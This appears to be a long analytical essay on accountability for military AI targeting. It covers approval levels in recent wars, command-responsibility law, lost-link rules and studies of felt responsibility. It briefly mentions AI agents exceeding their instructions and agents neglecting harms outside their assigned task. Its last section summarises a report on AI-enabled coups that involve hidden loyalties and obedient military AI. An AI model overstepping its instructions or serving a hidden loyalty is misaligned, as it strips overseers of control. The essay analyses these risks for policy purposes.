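The Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg revealed the change in June after seeing internal documents, and *le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report. Under the existing procedure, a person starts each action. The new version describes systems in which AI could start some steps while a person supervises.

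Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, reads too much into this by concluding that it ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger, since the steps could be as modest as opening a file on a possible target or sending a drone for a closer look. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of every engagement. A Joint Staff representative said the revision came from several years of work and drew on lessons from operations.

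Even modest automation can affect a commander's judgement. If software opens the file, collects the images and suggests a weapon, the case for attacking the target is already complete when the commander first sees it. In an ordinary strike on a rocket launcher, any of several people could drop the target before it reaches the commander.

The U.S. Air Force released its targeting doctrine on 1 May, incorporating updates from the joint version. *Doctrine Quarterly* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) lists 50 revised definitions, recent changes in how units deal with targets that appear during an operation, and new requirements for preventing and responding to civilian harm. The journal's summary does not mention AI or approval levels. The civilian-harm requirements are welcome, but they need specialists to carry them out, and the specialists were apparently not consulted at Minab.

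The Pentagon also made Maven a formal programme during the war. Its memo of 9 March said this would create clear lines of accountability for performance, according to Bloomberg (2026). Those lines may establish who has to fix the software but not who approves a strike it recommends.

### Ukraine

In Ukraine, a commander in each drone team decides whether to attack, and the main problem for this approval is losing the radio link. CSIS reports that software that recognises targets and helps with navigation is already routine there. This software lets some drones carry on after the link fails, when neither the pilot nor the commander can call them off.

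In June 2025, Ukraine used drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Each drone could then adjust its path without a signal, identify and rank targets with its own camera, and detonate on impact. The drone could therefore make the final choice within a group of targets that people had approved.

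Striking after losing contact is fairly safe on a military airfield, where almost anything that looks like a bomber is one. On a road, a minute without contact is long enough for a bus to pull in beside the targeted truck. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing the link, but operators normally flew them until the final dive, which left less time for such changes. The approving officer's rank does not affect the risk of such changes. A limit on how old an approval may be when the weapon strikes would be a better safeguard, and a similar limit on the age of the intelligence might have helped at Minab.

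Neither CSIS nor Just Security identifies the rank that may authorise an attack without a link, or explains how a drone unit's authority relates to that of the brigade it supports. Because Ukraine has a separate force for unmanned systems, a drone crew could in principle answer to one headquarters while flying over ground that another holds. The brigade commander would then need either authority over the crew or a quick way to contact it before it attacked a position that the brigade's troops were about to enter.

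Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, should make such coordination easier. It could also shift authority to higher ranks, because a general who can watch an attack on live video can interfere with it. There is no clear sign that this has happened.

### Which way authority moved

| War | Who approved strikes, on public accounts | Did the level move? | What happened to scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
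| Gaza | Mid-ranking officers, for many strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk | Down, by an order at the start of the war | Very brief checks on Lavender's targets, according to +972; the Israeli military disputes this |
| US strikes on Iran | Human commanders of unstated rank | Not known | Too thin at Minab, according to Bloomberg's sources; tighter since |
| Ukraine | A commander in the drone team, of unstated rank | No clear sign of a change | Ends early if the drone loses its link |

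Gaza is the only one of these wars in which authority clearly moved down the chain of command, and commanders made that change themselves. In the Iran war, formal authority probably stayed at roughly the same level while scrutiny at lower levels decreased. This conclusion is tentative because it rests mainly on anonymous accounts of one terrible strike. It is consistent with earlier evidence from air defence and experiments, in which people sometimes accepted a machine's mistakes even though they had full authority to reject its output.

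This is awkward for supporters of a matching hierarchy. If the law required the same approval levels for autonomous weapons as for other weapons, a wartime order that lowered those levels would apply to both. If a mid-ranking officer may risk 20 civilians with a bomb, the same officer could risk 20 with a swarm of drones.

Commanders sometimes need to lower the approval level, because a general cannot examine hundreds of targets a day. A statute could allow this but require a written order with a reason and an expiry date. Higher command would then have to decide again after, say, 30 days, when the shock of the first attack had faded and there was some evidence of what the change had done.

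### Records that would settle it

The Cove proposes that units keep a record of each AI-recommended strike, with the model, its confidence score, the evidence used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data. This would help investigators understand the recommendation. To find out whether approval levels held, they would also need:

- the orders that set the approval levels, with the date of every change;
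- the approving officer's rank and post, and the times at which the request arrived and the officer decided;
- the civilian-harm estimate, and the age of the intelligence behind it;
- the names of the staff who examined the target, and any objections they raised;
- the recommendations that officers rejected, as well as those they approved.

If lower ranks began approving strikes with the same expected harm, approval authority moved down the chain of command. If the ranks stayed the same but officers decided faster and rejected fewer strikes, scrutiny may have decreased. A short decision time alone does not prove this. The staff may have studied the target for a week before the commander spent a minute on it, which can be checked in the staff's records.

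A drop in the rejection rate is also ambiguous. Suppose officers reject 8% of recommendations when they handle ten an hour, but only 1% when they handle 60. The software might have produced better recommendations during the busy hours, or the officers might have stopped checking them. An independent team could re-examine 200 approvals from the busy hours, with no time pressure and only the information the officers had when they decided. If the team rejected about 16, the officers had probably stopped checking; if it rejected about two, the faster approvals were probably sound.

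Armed forces could publish much of their data on strike approvals without revealing a target or a source. A quarterly table could give the share approved at each rank, the median time per decision and the rejection rate. An enemy might learn from it how busy the staff were, but delaying publication by a few months would make that information nearly useless.

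## Does legal responsibility reach the named commander?

A complete record of a strike would show who approved it and what that officer knew, but it would not settle whether a court could convict the officer. A commander can be held legally responsible in three ways, each with its own test. The commander may be guilty of the attack itself or, under the doctrine of command responsibility, of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. A military court may also punish a commander for neglecting a duty, whether or not anyone committed a war crime.

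### The three routes

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon to kill civilians is as guilty as one who orders a gun crew to do it. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) explain in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that the commander need not want the deaths. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), it is enough to know that they will happen in the ordinary course of events. The ICC has read this as requiring virtual certainty, so recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway, is not enough. In the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, however, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness could make an attack on civilians a war crime.

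Command responsibility covers commanders who did not order the crime. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to make commanders teach their troops the law, prevent breaches, and suppress and report any that occur. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not excuse superiors who failed to take all feasible measures within their power if they knew of the breach or had information that should have led them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen.

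Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets out a fuller test. A prosecutor must prove that:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime that the court can try;
- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to;
- the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation;
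- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

Judges have disagreed about the last element, causation. The ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, in 2016 and acquitted him on appeal in 2018. In his case, some judges looked for a high probability that proper control would have prevented the crimes, while others thought the prosecutor did not need to prove causation.

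The standards of knowledge also differ. The Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a commander "had reason to know", meaning that information was available that put the commander on notice. The ICC's "should have known" standard is stricter because it requires commanders to seek out information. Buchan and Tsagourias read it as a negligence standard.

The dispute over knowledge goes back to General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines. In 1945 a US military commission sentenced him to death for failing to control troops who had murdered thousands of civilians. Yamashita said he had not known about the murders because the American attack had cut his communications. The US Supreme Court let the conviction stand. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that American forces had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's control of his army and then charged him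 with losing it. *Autonomous weapons systems* (Corn, 2016) traces the "should have known" theory to the Court's decision, though lawyers still argue about how much knowledge the decision required.

A commander whose drones the enemy has jammed could make a complaint similar to Yamashita's. But Yamashita did not choose to be cut off from his troops, whereas the drones' commander may have launched them expecting the link to fail. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a reasonable commander would not send a weapon where nobody can control it or reliably predict what it will do.

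The United States has ratified neither treaty, and its Uniform Code of Military Justice has no separate offence of command responsibility. The third route may therefore matter most for an American officer. Article 92 of the code punishes dereliction, which means wilfully or negligently failing to perform a duty that the person knew about or reasonably should have known about. The prosecutor does not have to prove that a subordinate committed a crime.

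### When the subordinate is a machine

A court can ask what a commander knew and did about a soldier's murder of a prisoner, but there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented if an autonomous munition destroys a clinic by mistake. The machine has no intent in the legal sense, and the people who launched it may have had no unlawful intent either.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow described a broader version of this problem in 2007, in an argument summarized by Kneer and Christen (2024) in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*. Sparrow imagines an aircraft with artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, for its own reasons and not because of a targeting error. He argues that blaming its programmer or commander would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home, and that punishing the machine would be pointless because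 it cannot suffer. This leaves a responsibility gap, in which nobody can justly be held responsible for the wrong. Sparrow concludes that states should not use such weapons, because a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

Unlike a radar-hunting munition, Sparrow's hypothetical aircraft learns from experience and revises its own goals. When the munition hits a clinic, it has matched an object to the wrong entry in its target library. But later writers argue that complex or opaque software can create the same gap in responsibility without learning, because its users still cannot predict what it will do.

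One reply is that the launch is the commander's own act and the weapon is only the means. This is close to the Pentagon's position, and it works well when the commander knew what the weapon would probably hit. If the commander did not know, the launch is still not a war crime. In response, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller compares machines' mistakes with people's, according to *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), which disputes his argument. The comparison is fair up to a point, since a gunner who honestly mistakes a clinic for a command post commits no war crime either. But one software fault can cause the same mistake in every munition that carries it, and after the first mistaken strike a commander can hardly claim that the next was unforeseeable.

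Buchan and Tsagourias would instead extend command responsibility to cover machines. They write about cyber weapons, but their reasoning also applies to autonomous weapons. Like a soldier, an autonomous weapon works within a system of orders, supervision and correction, and a commander can withdraw or replace it. They argue that a commander can be responsible for a subordinate's wrongful act even if the subordinate has committed no crime. For example, a soldier with a severe mental impairment who kills civilians may be innocent, but a commander who could have prevented the killing and did nothing may still be guilty.

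A criminal court might not accept the analogy. The impaired soldier, unlike the weapon, is a person under command, and Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. A prosecutor could answer that Article 28 concerns who is liable for a crime and does not define one, but the first commander to face such a charge would still have a good defence. The theory also fails for a weapon that leaves its commander's framework altogether. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that the commander then lacks effective control, so the commander would be liable only for having sent the weapon.

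A third reply is to hold the state responsible instead of looking for a guilty individual. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. This can help victims when no prosecution is possible. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner, without admitting legal liability. The settlement came eight years after the attack and did not require any officer to account for the decision to fire.

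### One clinic, two cases

Suppose that during the brigade's hunt for radars, a munition mistakes a satellite terminal beside a clinic for an air-defence radar and destroys the terminal and the clinic, killing nine people. The munition was within its assigned area and time limit and was running the approved software. The clinic had opened the week before and was not on the map. The brigade commander had read the test results and approved the mission based on a careful estimate of civilian harm.

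The commander did not intend to attack the clinic or know that the munition would hit it, and so is not guilty of a war crime on these facts. Command responsibility does not apply either, even if a court accepts the machine as a subordinate, because the commander had no reason to expect the strike. A disciplinary charge would require a neglected duty, so an intelligence officer who had a report about the clinic and failed to update the map might face one, but the commander probably would not. Even the state may not be responsible, because lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the law of war.

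Suppose the facts are the same, except that two days earlier the manufacturer warned in a bulletin that this software mistakes one in ten satellite terminals of that type for a radar. The commander read the bulletin and launched anyway, without restricting the mission. If there were three such terminals in the box, the chance of at least one false match was about 27 per cent.

That is an appalling risk to take with civilians, but it is far from virtual certainty, so the ICC would probably not convict the commander of directing an attack against them. A court that treats recklessness as sufficient for guilt might convict. An American military court could also consider involuntary manslaughter, which covers deaths caused by culpable negligence.

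In a large enough operation, a mistake is almost certain. If the munitions are expected to make five false matches, the chance of at least one is over 99 per cent. The commander then knows that a mistake will happen but not where. Artillery officers are in a similar position, because some of their shells will land in the wrong place over a long campaign. This does not make them guilty of aiming at civilians, but they must count the likely misses when they judge whether civilian harm would be excessive. A commander of autonomous munitions should count the likely false matches in the same way.

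Command responsibility depends on whether the court treats the munition as the commander's subordinate. If the court requires a human subordinate who committed a crime, there may not be one, since the drone crew launched on orders and may never have seen the bulletin. If it accepts the munition as the subordinate, the case is strong, because the commander knew of the fault and could have grounded the munitions but did not. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that failing to correct a known malfunction also establishes the causal link.

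The different standards of knowledge would matter if the commander had not read the bulletin. If it lay unopened in the commander's inbox, the information was available, so the commander "had reason to know". If headquarters never forwarded it but would have done so on request, only the ICC's "should have known" standard might apply. Buchan and Tsagourias add that commanders cannot excuse themselves by saying they do not understand the technology.

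| Route | No warning | Known fault ignored |
|---|---|---|
| The commander's own attack | No crime without intent or knowledge | Hard to prove at the ICC; possible where recklessness is enough |
| Command responsibility, human subordinates only | Not liable | Probably not liable, unless a subordinate committed a crime |
| Command responsibility, extended to machines | Not liable, with no reason to know | Probably liable |
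| Military discipline | Not liable unless the commander neglected a duty | Probably liable |
| State responsibility | Disputed if the mistake was reasonable | Probably responsible |

A fault that the commander had no warning of can become a known fault within minutes. Once the operator reports that a munition has hit a clinic, the commander knows that the others may do the same, so leaving them in the air is a new decision. If the brigade commander dies after the strike and a deputy takes over, the deputy is responsible for the munitions still flying but is not liable for the clinic, because international courts have refused to hold commanders liable for crimes committed before they took charge. Buchan and Tsagourias think the deputy should at least have a duty to deal with past crimes.

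### What naming a commander adds

Investigators would question the commander designated under the HALO Act first, but the designation could not establish that the commander had the knowledge or intent required for a war crime.

Being named by the Act would not prove that a commander had control. The Yugoslavia tribunal presumed that a formal commander had effective control, but the accused could rebut this. A four-star general whom the Act named for every strike in a region could do so by showing that brigade commanders had made the decisions and that the drones were out of contact. Someone with real control can also be liable without a title. Buchan and Tsagourias would include a programmer in the very rare case where the programmer in effect shared command of the operation.

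*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) lists equating traceability with accountability among the most common confusions in this debate. The Pentagon's own wording contributes to this confusion. Under an AI principle the department adopted in 2020, people remain responsible for the "use, and outcomes" of its systems (examined in the Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC*). No criminal court applies a rule this broad, because a bad outcome alone does not make anyone guilty.

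Naming an officer can still change that officer's legal position if specific duties come with the role. If the brigade commander had skipped one of the HALO Act's quarterly reviews, and that review would have turned up the bulletin, a prosecutor would have a straightforward case for dereliction. Without the Act, the prosecutor would first have to prove that looking for such warnings was the commander's job. Congress could strengthen the Act by adding a duty to check for known faults before each mission.

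Naming someone also helps the public get an explanation. Kneer and Christen describe a scheme that separates gaps in blame from gaps in public accountability, where citizens cannot find out why an official body did something. An officer who has to explain the clinic strike in public narrows the gap in public accountability, even if the explanation shows that nobody was to blame.

### Is it fair to the commander?

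Blame normally requires some control over what happened. Kneer and Christen give the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless if she had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the failure. The brigade commander in the first version of the clinic strike is in much the same position. Convicting that officer would satisfy a public desire for punishment, but it would teach the next commander only that careful preparation is no defence.

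The burden on the commander looks even heavier when events move fast. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes a hypothetical drone that clears a room ahead of soldiers and kills someone it wrongly identifies as a combatant. Nobody in the team could reliably have stopped it in time, so the paper considers it unfair to place all the responsibility on the commander and argues for placing it on institutions instead. The Cove similarly objects that Australian commanders must answer for AI recommendations that they neither built nor reviewed and cannot fully audit.

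Corn would shift much of the liability to the officials who approve the weapon. A field commander can train and discipline soldiers but has almost no influence on how an autonomous weapon assesses targets. So if the weapon's use violates the law and its approval process was objectively inadequate, Corn would hold the approving official responsible. In the United States, that could mean the senior reviewers under Directive 3000.09. They can refuse to field the weapon, so it is fair to hold them accountable for what the tests revealed.

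Existing doctrine does not extend command responsibility to procurement officials, as Corn acknowledges, because they rarely command anyone. Buchan and Tsagourias reject command responsibility for people who authorise weapons because those people do not control the weapons in the field. Congress could create a separate offence, but proving it would be difficult if the approval was years old and the software had changed several times since. The new offence should also not excuse a commander who read the bulletin and launched anyway.

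Some philosophers propose that people agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, an arrangement Oimann and Salatino (2025) call "blank check" liability in *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*. This would formally close the gap in responsibility. But an officer who can lose a command by declining does not agree freely, and a rule that ignores fault punishes careful and careless officers equally.

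A fairer law would require the named commander to explain every bad strike, but would punish that officer only for what they could have known about and prevented. Superiors could still remove a commander they had lost confidence in, as navies do with captains, without accusing the officer of a crime.

### Who feels responsible

Naming a commander is also meant to make that person more careful, which depends partly on whether giving an order feels like taking the action oneself. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had 36 women take turns as commander, agent and victim. The commander told the agent whether to give the victim a painful electric shock, and each shock earned the commander and the agent five cents.

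The researchers asked people how responsible they had felt, and also had them estimate the delay between an act and its effect. People tend to judge this delay as shorter than it is when the act is voluntary, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of having caused the effect. Agents estimated 437 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 487 when they followed orders. Commanders estimated 477 when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched. By this measure, commanders had no stronger sense of causing a shock when they ordered it than when they watched someone else give it. Yet they rated their responsibility at 81.5 per cent, about twice the 41 per cent that agents reported under orders.

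A later pair of experiments tested a machine in the agent's place. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, had participants direct either a person or a robot to give the shocks. In a third condition, participants were intermediaries who passed the experimenter's orders on to a person. The average ratings of their own responsibility were:

| Role | First study | Second study |
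|---|---|---|
| Commander of a robot | 82% | 86% |
| Commander of a person | 81% | 76% |
| Intermediary | 56% | 56% |

The difference between robot and person was inconclusive in the first study and clear in the second. So there is no sign that people feel less responsible because a machine carries out their order. But the robot was a simple device that always pressed the button it was told to press, so the result may not apply to a weapon that selects its own targets. Most participants were in their twenties, and the orders were not military.

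The low rating for intermediaries may matter more in an army, where most officers spend much of their time passing on decisions from above. If a general approves a mission and a colonel relays it, the colonel may not feel that the decision was theirs, even if they are the named commander.

Machines that give advice seem to affect people differently from machines that follow orders. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with an AI, whether it was aggressive or cautious. This is a reason to worry that the HALO Act appears to exempt much of the targeting software at headquarters.

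Outside observers of a strike blame commanders for what machines do. Kneer and Christen gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's story in which either a human pilot or an AI flew the aircraft. Oimann and Salatino report that Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible in both cases, while Americans and Germans blamed the commander more when the pilot was an AI. Participants were also willing to blame the AI itself, which no court can punish, and they still blamed the commander who sent it less than they blamed a human pilot.

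### What a safety lead did for teams of AI agents

A recent study of AI agents suggests that naming someone can prevent harm even without punishment. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. The tasks were all civilian: a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a news recommender, and a set of consulting proposals.

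In the sepsis task, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. The program had to catch nearly all sepsis cases while keeping costs down, and the agents could not fully achieve both. Teams often built programs that missed more patients than a single agent's did. Their agents were less likely to test the whole program and, when they noticed harm, less likely to fix it, apparently because the harm lay outside their assigned part.

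The researchers then made one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points across the models, about seven more of the test's 28 sepsis patients. About three-quarters of the gain came from testing more and from finding and fixing more problems. On its own, appointing a lead gave uneven results, with weaker ones on two of the five models. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a written safety document from the manager.

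Two similar-looking changes did not reliably help: telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety, and requiring the agents to refer safety concerns to the manager for a decision.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's Claude models, and human officers may behave differently. But if human staffs behave at all similarly, a distant general to whom everyone refers concerns would be a poor choice of designated commander. A better choice would be an officer who is close enough to the mission to read the manufacturer's bulletin and has the authority to ground all 24 munitions without asking anyone.

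## Can a machine fill a subordinate's place?

An officer with the authority to ground all 24 munitions must also decide how far to rely on them in flight. Commanders can rely on soldiers because a good subordinate understands the purpose of an order, reports what happens, acts sensibly when out of contact and refuses a plainly criminal order. A matching hierarchy copies a system of ranks that works only if the lowest rank does these things. An autonomous weapon does some of them well and others hardly at all.

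### Tasks and purposes

The case for trusting machines with a mission starts from how armies come to trust people. Mark McCallum's 2019 article for The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence website, traces mission command to Prussia's reforms after its defeat by Napoleon. Australian doctrine says mission command requires mutual trust. A colonel cannot know what a lieutenant is thinking, but the army has selected, trained and tested its lieutenants until their behaviour is fairly predictable.

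McCallum would build trust in machines the same way, with military aviation as the model. Air forces certify how engineers design, build and maintain an aircraft, and separately test whether its crew are still fit to fly. A weapon that learns from data would need both kinds of check. Someone would have to approve its training data, and it would have to pass regular tests, for the missions and surroundings it was about to face, to keep its licence. The radar-hunting munitions might be licensed to attack three types of radar over open farmland but nothing over a city. A licence like that would be more useful to a brigade commander than most test reports because it takes only a few seconds to read.

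Armies value initiative mostly in situations nobody anticipated, which tests do not cover. Suppose a platoon is clearing the path for the helicopters, finds the radars driving away from the route, then comes across an anti-aircraft gun that nobody had reported. A lieutenant who knows about the helicopters would let the radars go and attack the gun. The munitions would attack any departing radar that was still transmitting and fly past the gun, because guns are not in their library. The brigade could add guns next time, but that would not prepare the munitions for the next unexpected threat.

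More capable AI narrows this gap. A language model that had the operation order could probably work out that the gun mattered. But software allowed to depart from its orders to serve their purpose can also do so wrongly. OpenAI and Anthropic both published cases in 2026 in which their AI agents exceeded their instructions. There is also a risk that 24 copies of a program may all misread the colonel's purpose at once, whereas a lieutenant who misreads it makes one mistake in one place.

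The White House's June memorandum, NSPM-11, requires military AI to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape a system's internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives, and "controllable", meaning that they can monitor and correct it. These properties do not help much if the objective has gone out of date and nobody can reach the machine.

Trust also involves a willingness to suffer the consequences if it is misplaced. The article in The Forge suggests that people who let software choose a film will still want human bonds and shared danger when their own lives or legal liability are at stake. That may be true of some commanders, but the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system too readily.

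For now, commanders would do better to give a munition a task and keep people responsible for the purpose. The commander turns the purpose into control measures, and an operator watches for when the task no longer serves that purpose. This arrangement fits Cherry and Johnson's comparison with a platoon's standing orders, but it doesn't give the munition the freedom a platoon has within those orders.

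### Reporting back

Machines are often better than people at routine reports. On the USS Vincennes, a sailor reported that the airliner was descending when the ship's own data showed it climbing. Nor is a munition's position log distorted by wishful thinking or a wish to please a superior. But the log holds only what engineers decided to record, while a sergeant can also mention that it is market day and the road is unusually busy.

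Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to give their operators transparent feedback on system status. The U.S. Senate's HALO Act would add feedback, in real or near-real time, on the quality and sufficiency of the data behind a weapon's behaviour. This is an improvement because the data can be inadequate even when every component is working normally. If a munition's camera fogs up, for example, the munition may be identifying its target from a radio signal alone. An operator who knew that would probably call off the attack, but the operator can learn this only while the link to the munition works.

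### Two rules for a lost link

A platoon that loses radio contact can use its last orders and its own judgement to decide whether to press on, wait or withdraw. The first version of Directive 3000.09, from 2012, allowed armed drones much less. The Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed or degraded, they could not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. A drone that lost contact could still finish its attack on a tank the operator had chosen earlier.

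That rule did not cover autonomous weapons. It was one of the conditions for skipping the senior reviews, so top officials could still have approved a weapon that did not meet it.

The Department of Defense dropped the rule when it reissued the directive in 2023, but the practical change was fairly small. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so under the 2023 text it needs senior review unless another exemption applies. Once officials have approved it, the weapon may keep choosing targets without a link as long as it stays within its limits on time, area and other conditions. Otherwise it must break off, because it cannot receive instructions from an operator.

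The department evidently expects some weapons to keep fighting when jammed. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, but specifies that minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level, not avoiding all risk by never attacking.

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the limit on area was new. The department therefore cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the revision also loosened a safeguard. Under the old text, a supervised defensive weapon could skip senior review only if it was near people who could shut it down by hand after a malfunction. A networked weapon can now skip that review with nobody nearby, so a broken link could leave no one close enough to shut it down.

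Section 3(f) of the HALO Act restores the 2012 rule with two changes. It covers autonomous as well as semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. It also adds "general classes or specific types of targets" to the list of what a cut-off weapon may not attack unless an authorised operator has selected it beforehand.

Those added words are ambiguous. Suppose an operator selects a model of radar before launch, the link fails, and a munition then finds a radar of that model. The attack is unlawful if the words require an operator to have selected that particular radar, but lawful if selecting the model is enough.

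The strict reading follows the text more closely, since the radar is an individual target that no operator has selected. But it makes the new words redundant, because any attack on a type of target is also an attack on an individual target, and courts generally avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. The loose reading gives the new words an effect, but it would make the safeguard nearly meaningless, since every autonomous weapon of this kind carries a list of target types that people approved.

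The table below shows what the rules would permit in the radar hunt after the link fails. Its 2012 column shows what they would have meant for a semi-autonomous version of the munition.

| Attack after the link fails | 2012 directive | 2023 directive | HALO Act, strict reading | HALO Act, loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a radar that an operator had picked | Allowed | Allowed within the mission's limits | Allowed | Allowed |
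| On another radar of an approved type, inside the box | Not without senior approval of the weapon | Allowed if the weapon has approval as an autonomous one | Forbidden | Allowed |
| On a type that nobody approved | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Read strictly, the HALO Act departs from its own principle of mirroring. A platoon that loses radio contact keeps the authority it had, while a munition that loses contact would immediately lose most of its authority. That difference is defensible because the platoon can notice that the situation has changed. Congress should still specify which reading it intends, since the two would lead to almost opposite kinds of weapons.

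### A weapon built for jamming

Autonomous weapons could operate where communications are poor or absent, which is one reason to build them (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Michael Horowitz made the same point in War on the Rocks in 2025, as US forces prepared for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. He argues that the important human judgement comes before deployment, when someone authorises the use of force.

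The strict version of section 3(f) would take away much of this advantage. Once the enemy jammed the link, the brigade's 24 munitions would become semi-autonomous weapons with no selected targets, so the enemy would not need to shoot any of them down. Forces that operate radars tend to put jammers beside them, so jamming a small part of the box might protect all five radars the staff expect to find.

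The munitions would still have some use, however. A munition that found a radar in a jammed area could fly out, send a picture, wait for an operator to select the target, and go back to attack it on its own. If the jamming reached 2 kilometres, a munition flying at 100 kilometres an hour would need 72 seconds each way. With a minute for the operator's decision, the detour would take about three and a half minutes. If the jamming reached 20 kilometres, it would take 25 minutes, and a mobile radar would probably have left.

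A weak data link may also be enough. An operator can select a target from one still picture, and a 50-kilobyte photograph takes 40 seconds to send at 10 kilobits a second, a rate far too slow for live video. Munitions could pass the picture to one another until it reached one with a signal. The strict rule would therefore hinder operations only a little under local jamming, but a great deal under jamming across a whole region, which is what Horowitz has in mind.

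A new clinic, a friendly patrol or a ceasefire can make an attack wrong after launch, and a weapon that has lost communications cannot be called off. People can fail in the same way. The Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda kept fighting on a Philippine island until 1974, 29 years after the war had ended, because no superior he recognised had told him to stop. A munition with a 90-minute battery cannot continue for years without new orders.

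A graded rule would be better than either reading of section 3(f). An article from West Point's Modern War Institute recommends that a system lose permissions as soon as the evidence behind them degrades and regain them slowly. In the radar hunt, a munition that lost its link might keep permission to attack only radars transmitting in open ground, far from any building. When the link returned, an operator would check the munition's position and orders before restoring its other permissions.

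An enemy could exploit the slow recovery. If restoring permissions took two minutes, a ten-second burst of jamming every two minutes would keep the munitions restricted for the whole mission. The munitions could still attack the safest targets, whereas under the strict rule they could attack none. The commander would also know in advance which attacks could go ahead without a link.

### The soldier's duty to refuse

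American troops must obey lawful orders, and military courts presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful. The US Manual for Courts-Martial excludes patently illegal orders, such as an order to commit a crime, from that presumption. A soldier who carries out such an order cannot use obedience as a defence if they knew it was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires troops to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. The Rome Statute also denies the defence of obedience for manifestly unlawful orders, and treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

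The best-known American case is the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. Lieutenant William Calley said he had followed orders when he killed unarmed villagers, but a court-martial convicted him of murder. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between American soldiers and a group of villagers and got the villagers out.

The duty to refuse unlawful orders does not let a soldier refuse an order that seems unwise, and anyone who refuses an order of doubtful legality risks punishment if a court later finds it lawful. The duty never comes up in most strikes, but it matters in the rare case where a commander orders an atrocity and needs other people to carry it out.

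A munition carries out its program whatever the commander's motives. Its small crew can refuse to launch it, but they may know only the assigned area and the target type. The HALO Act would have a weapon refer an unlawful action to the designated commander, which would be a poor safeguard if that commander had ordered the crime.

### Obedient machines and people at the top

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, considers the most extreme form of this worry, a coup carried out with AI. Anyone who wants to seize a state has always needed many helpers, including soldiers to hold the streets and officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI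 can do the helpers' work, a small group could seize power without their consent.

They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might openly insist on military systems that obey one person. Someone who helps build a system might give it a loyalty that stays hidden until the coup. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves. Among other remedies, they recommend rules against AI assisting coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and dividing control of military AI so that no small group can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

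The argument applies to forces large enough to police a city, not to two dozen radar-hunting munitions, and it depends on how few people those forces need. At three people per drone, the low end of the CSIS figure for Ukraine, a force flying 24,000 drones at once would need 72,000 people. If one operator could supervise 24 drones, it would need 1,000 operators. Mechanics and suppliers would add to both numbers, but a coup plotter would still need far fewer people to cooperate and could more easily choose them for loyalty.

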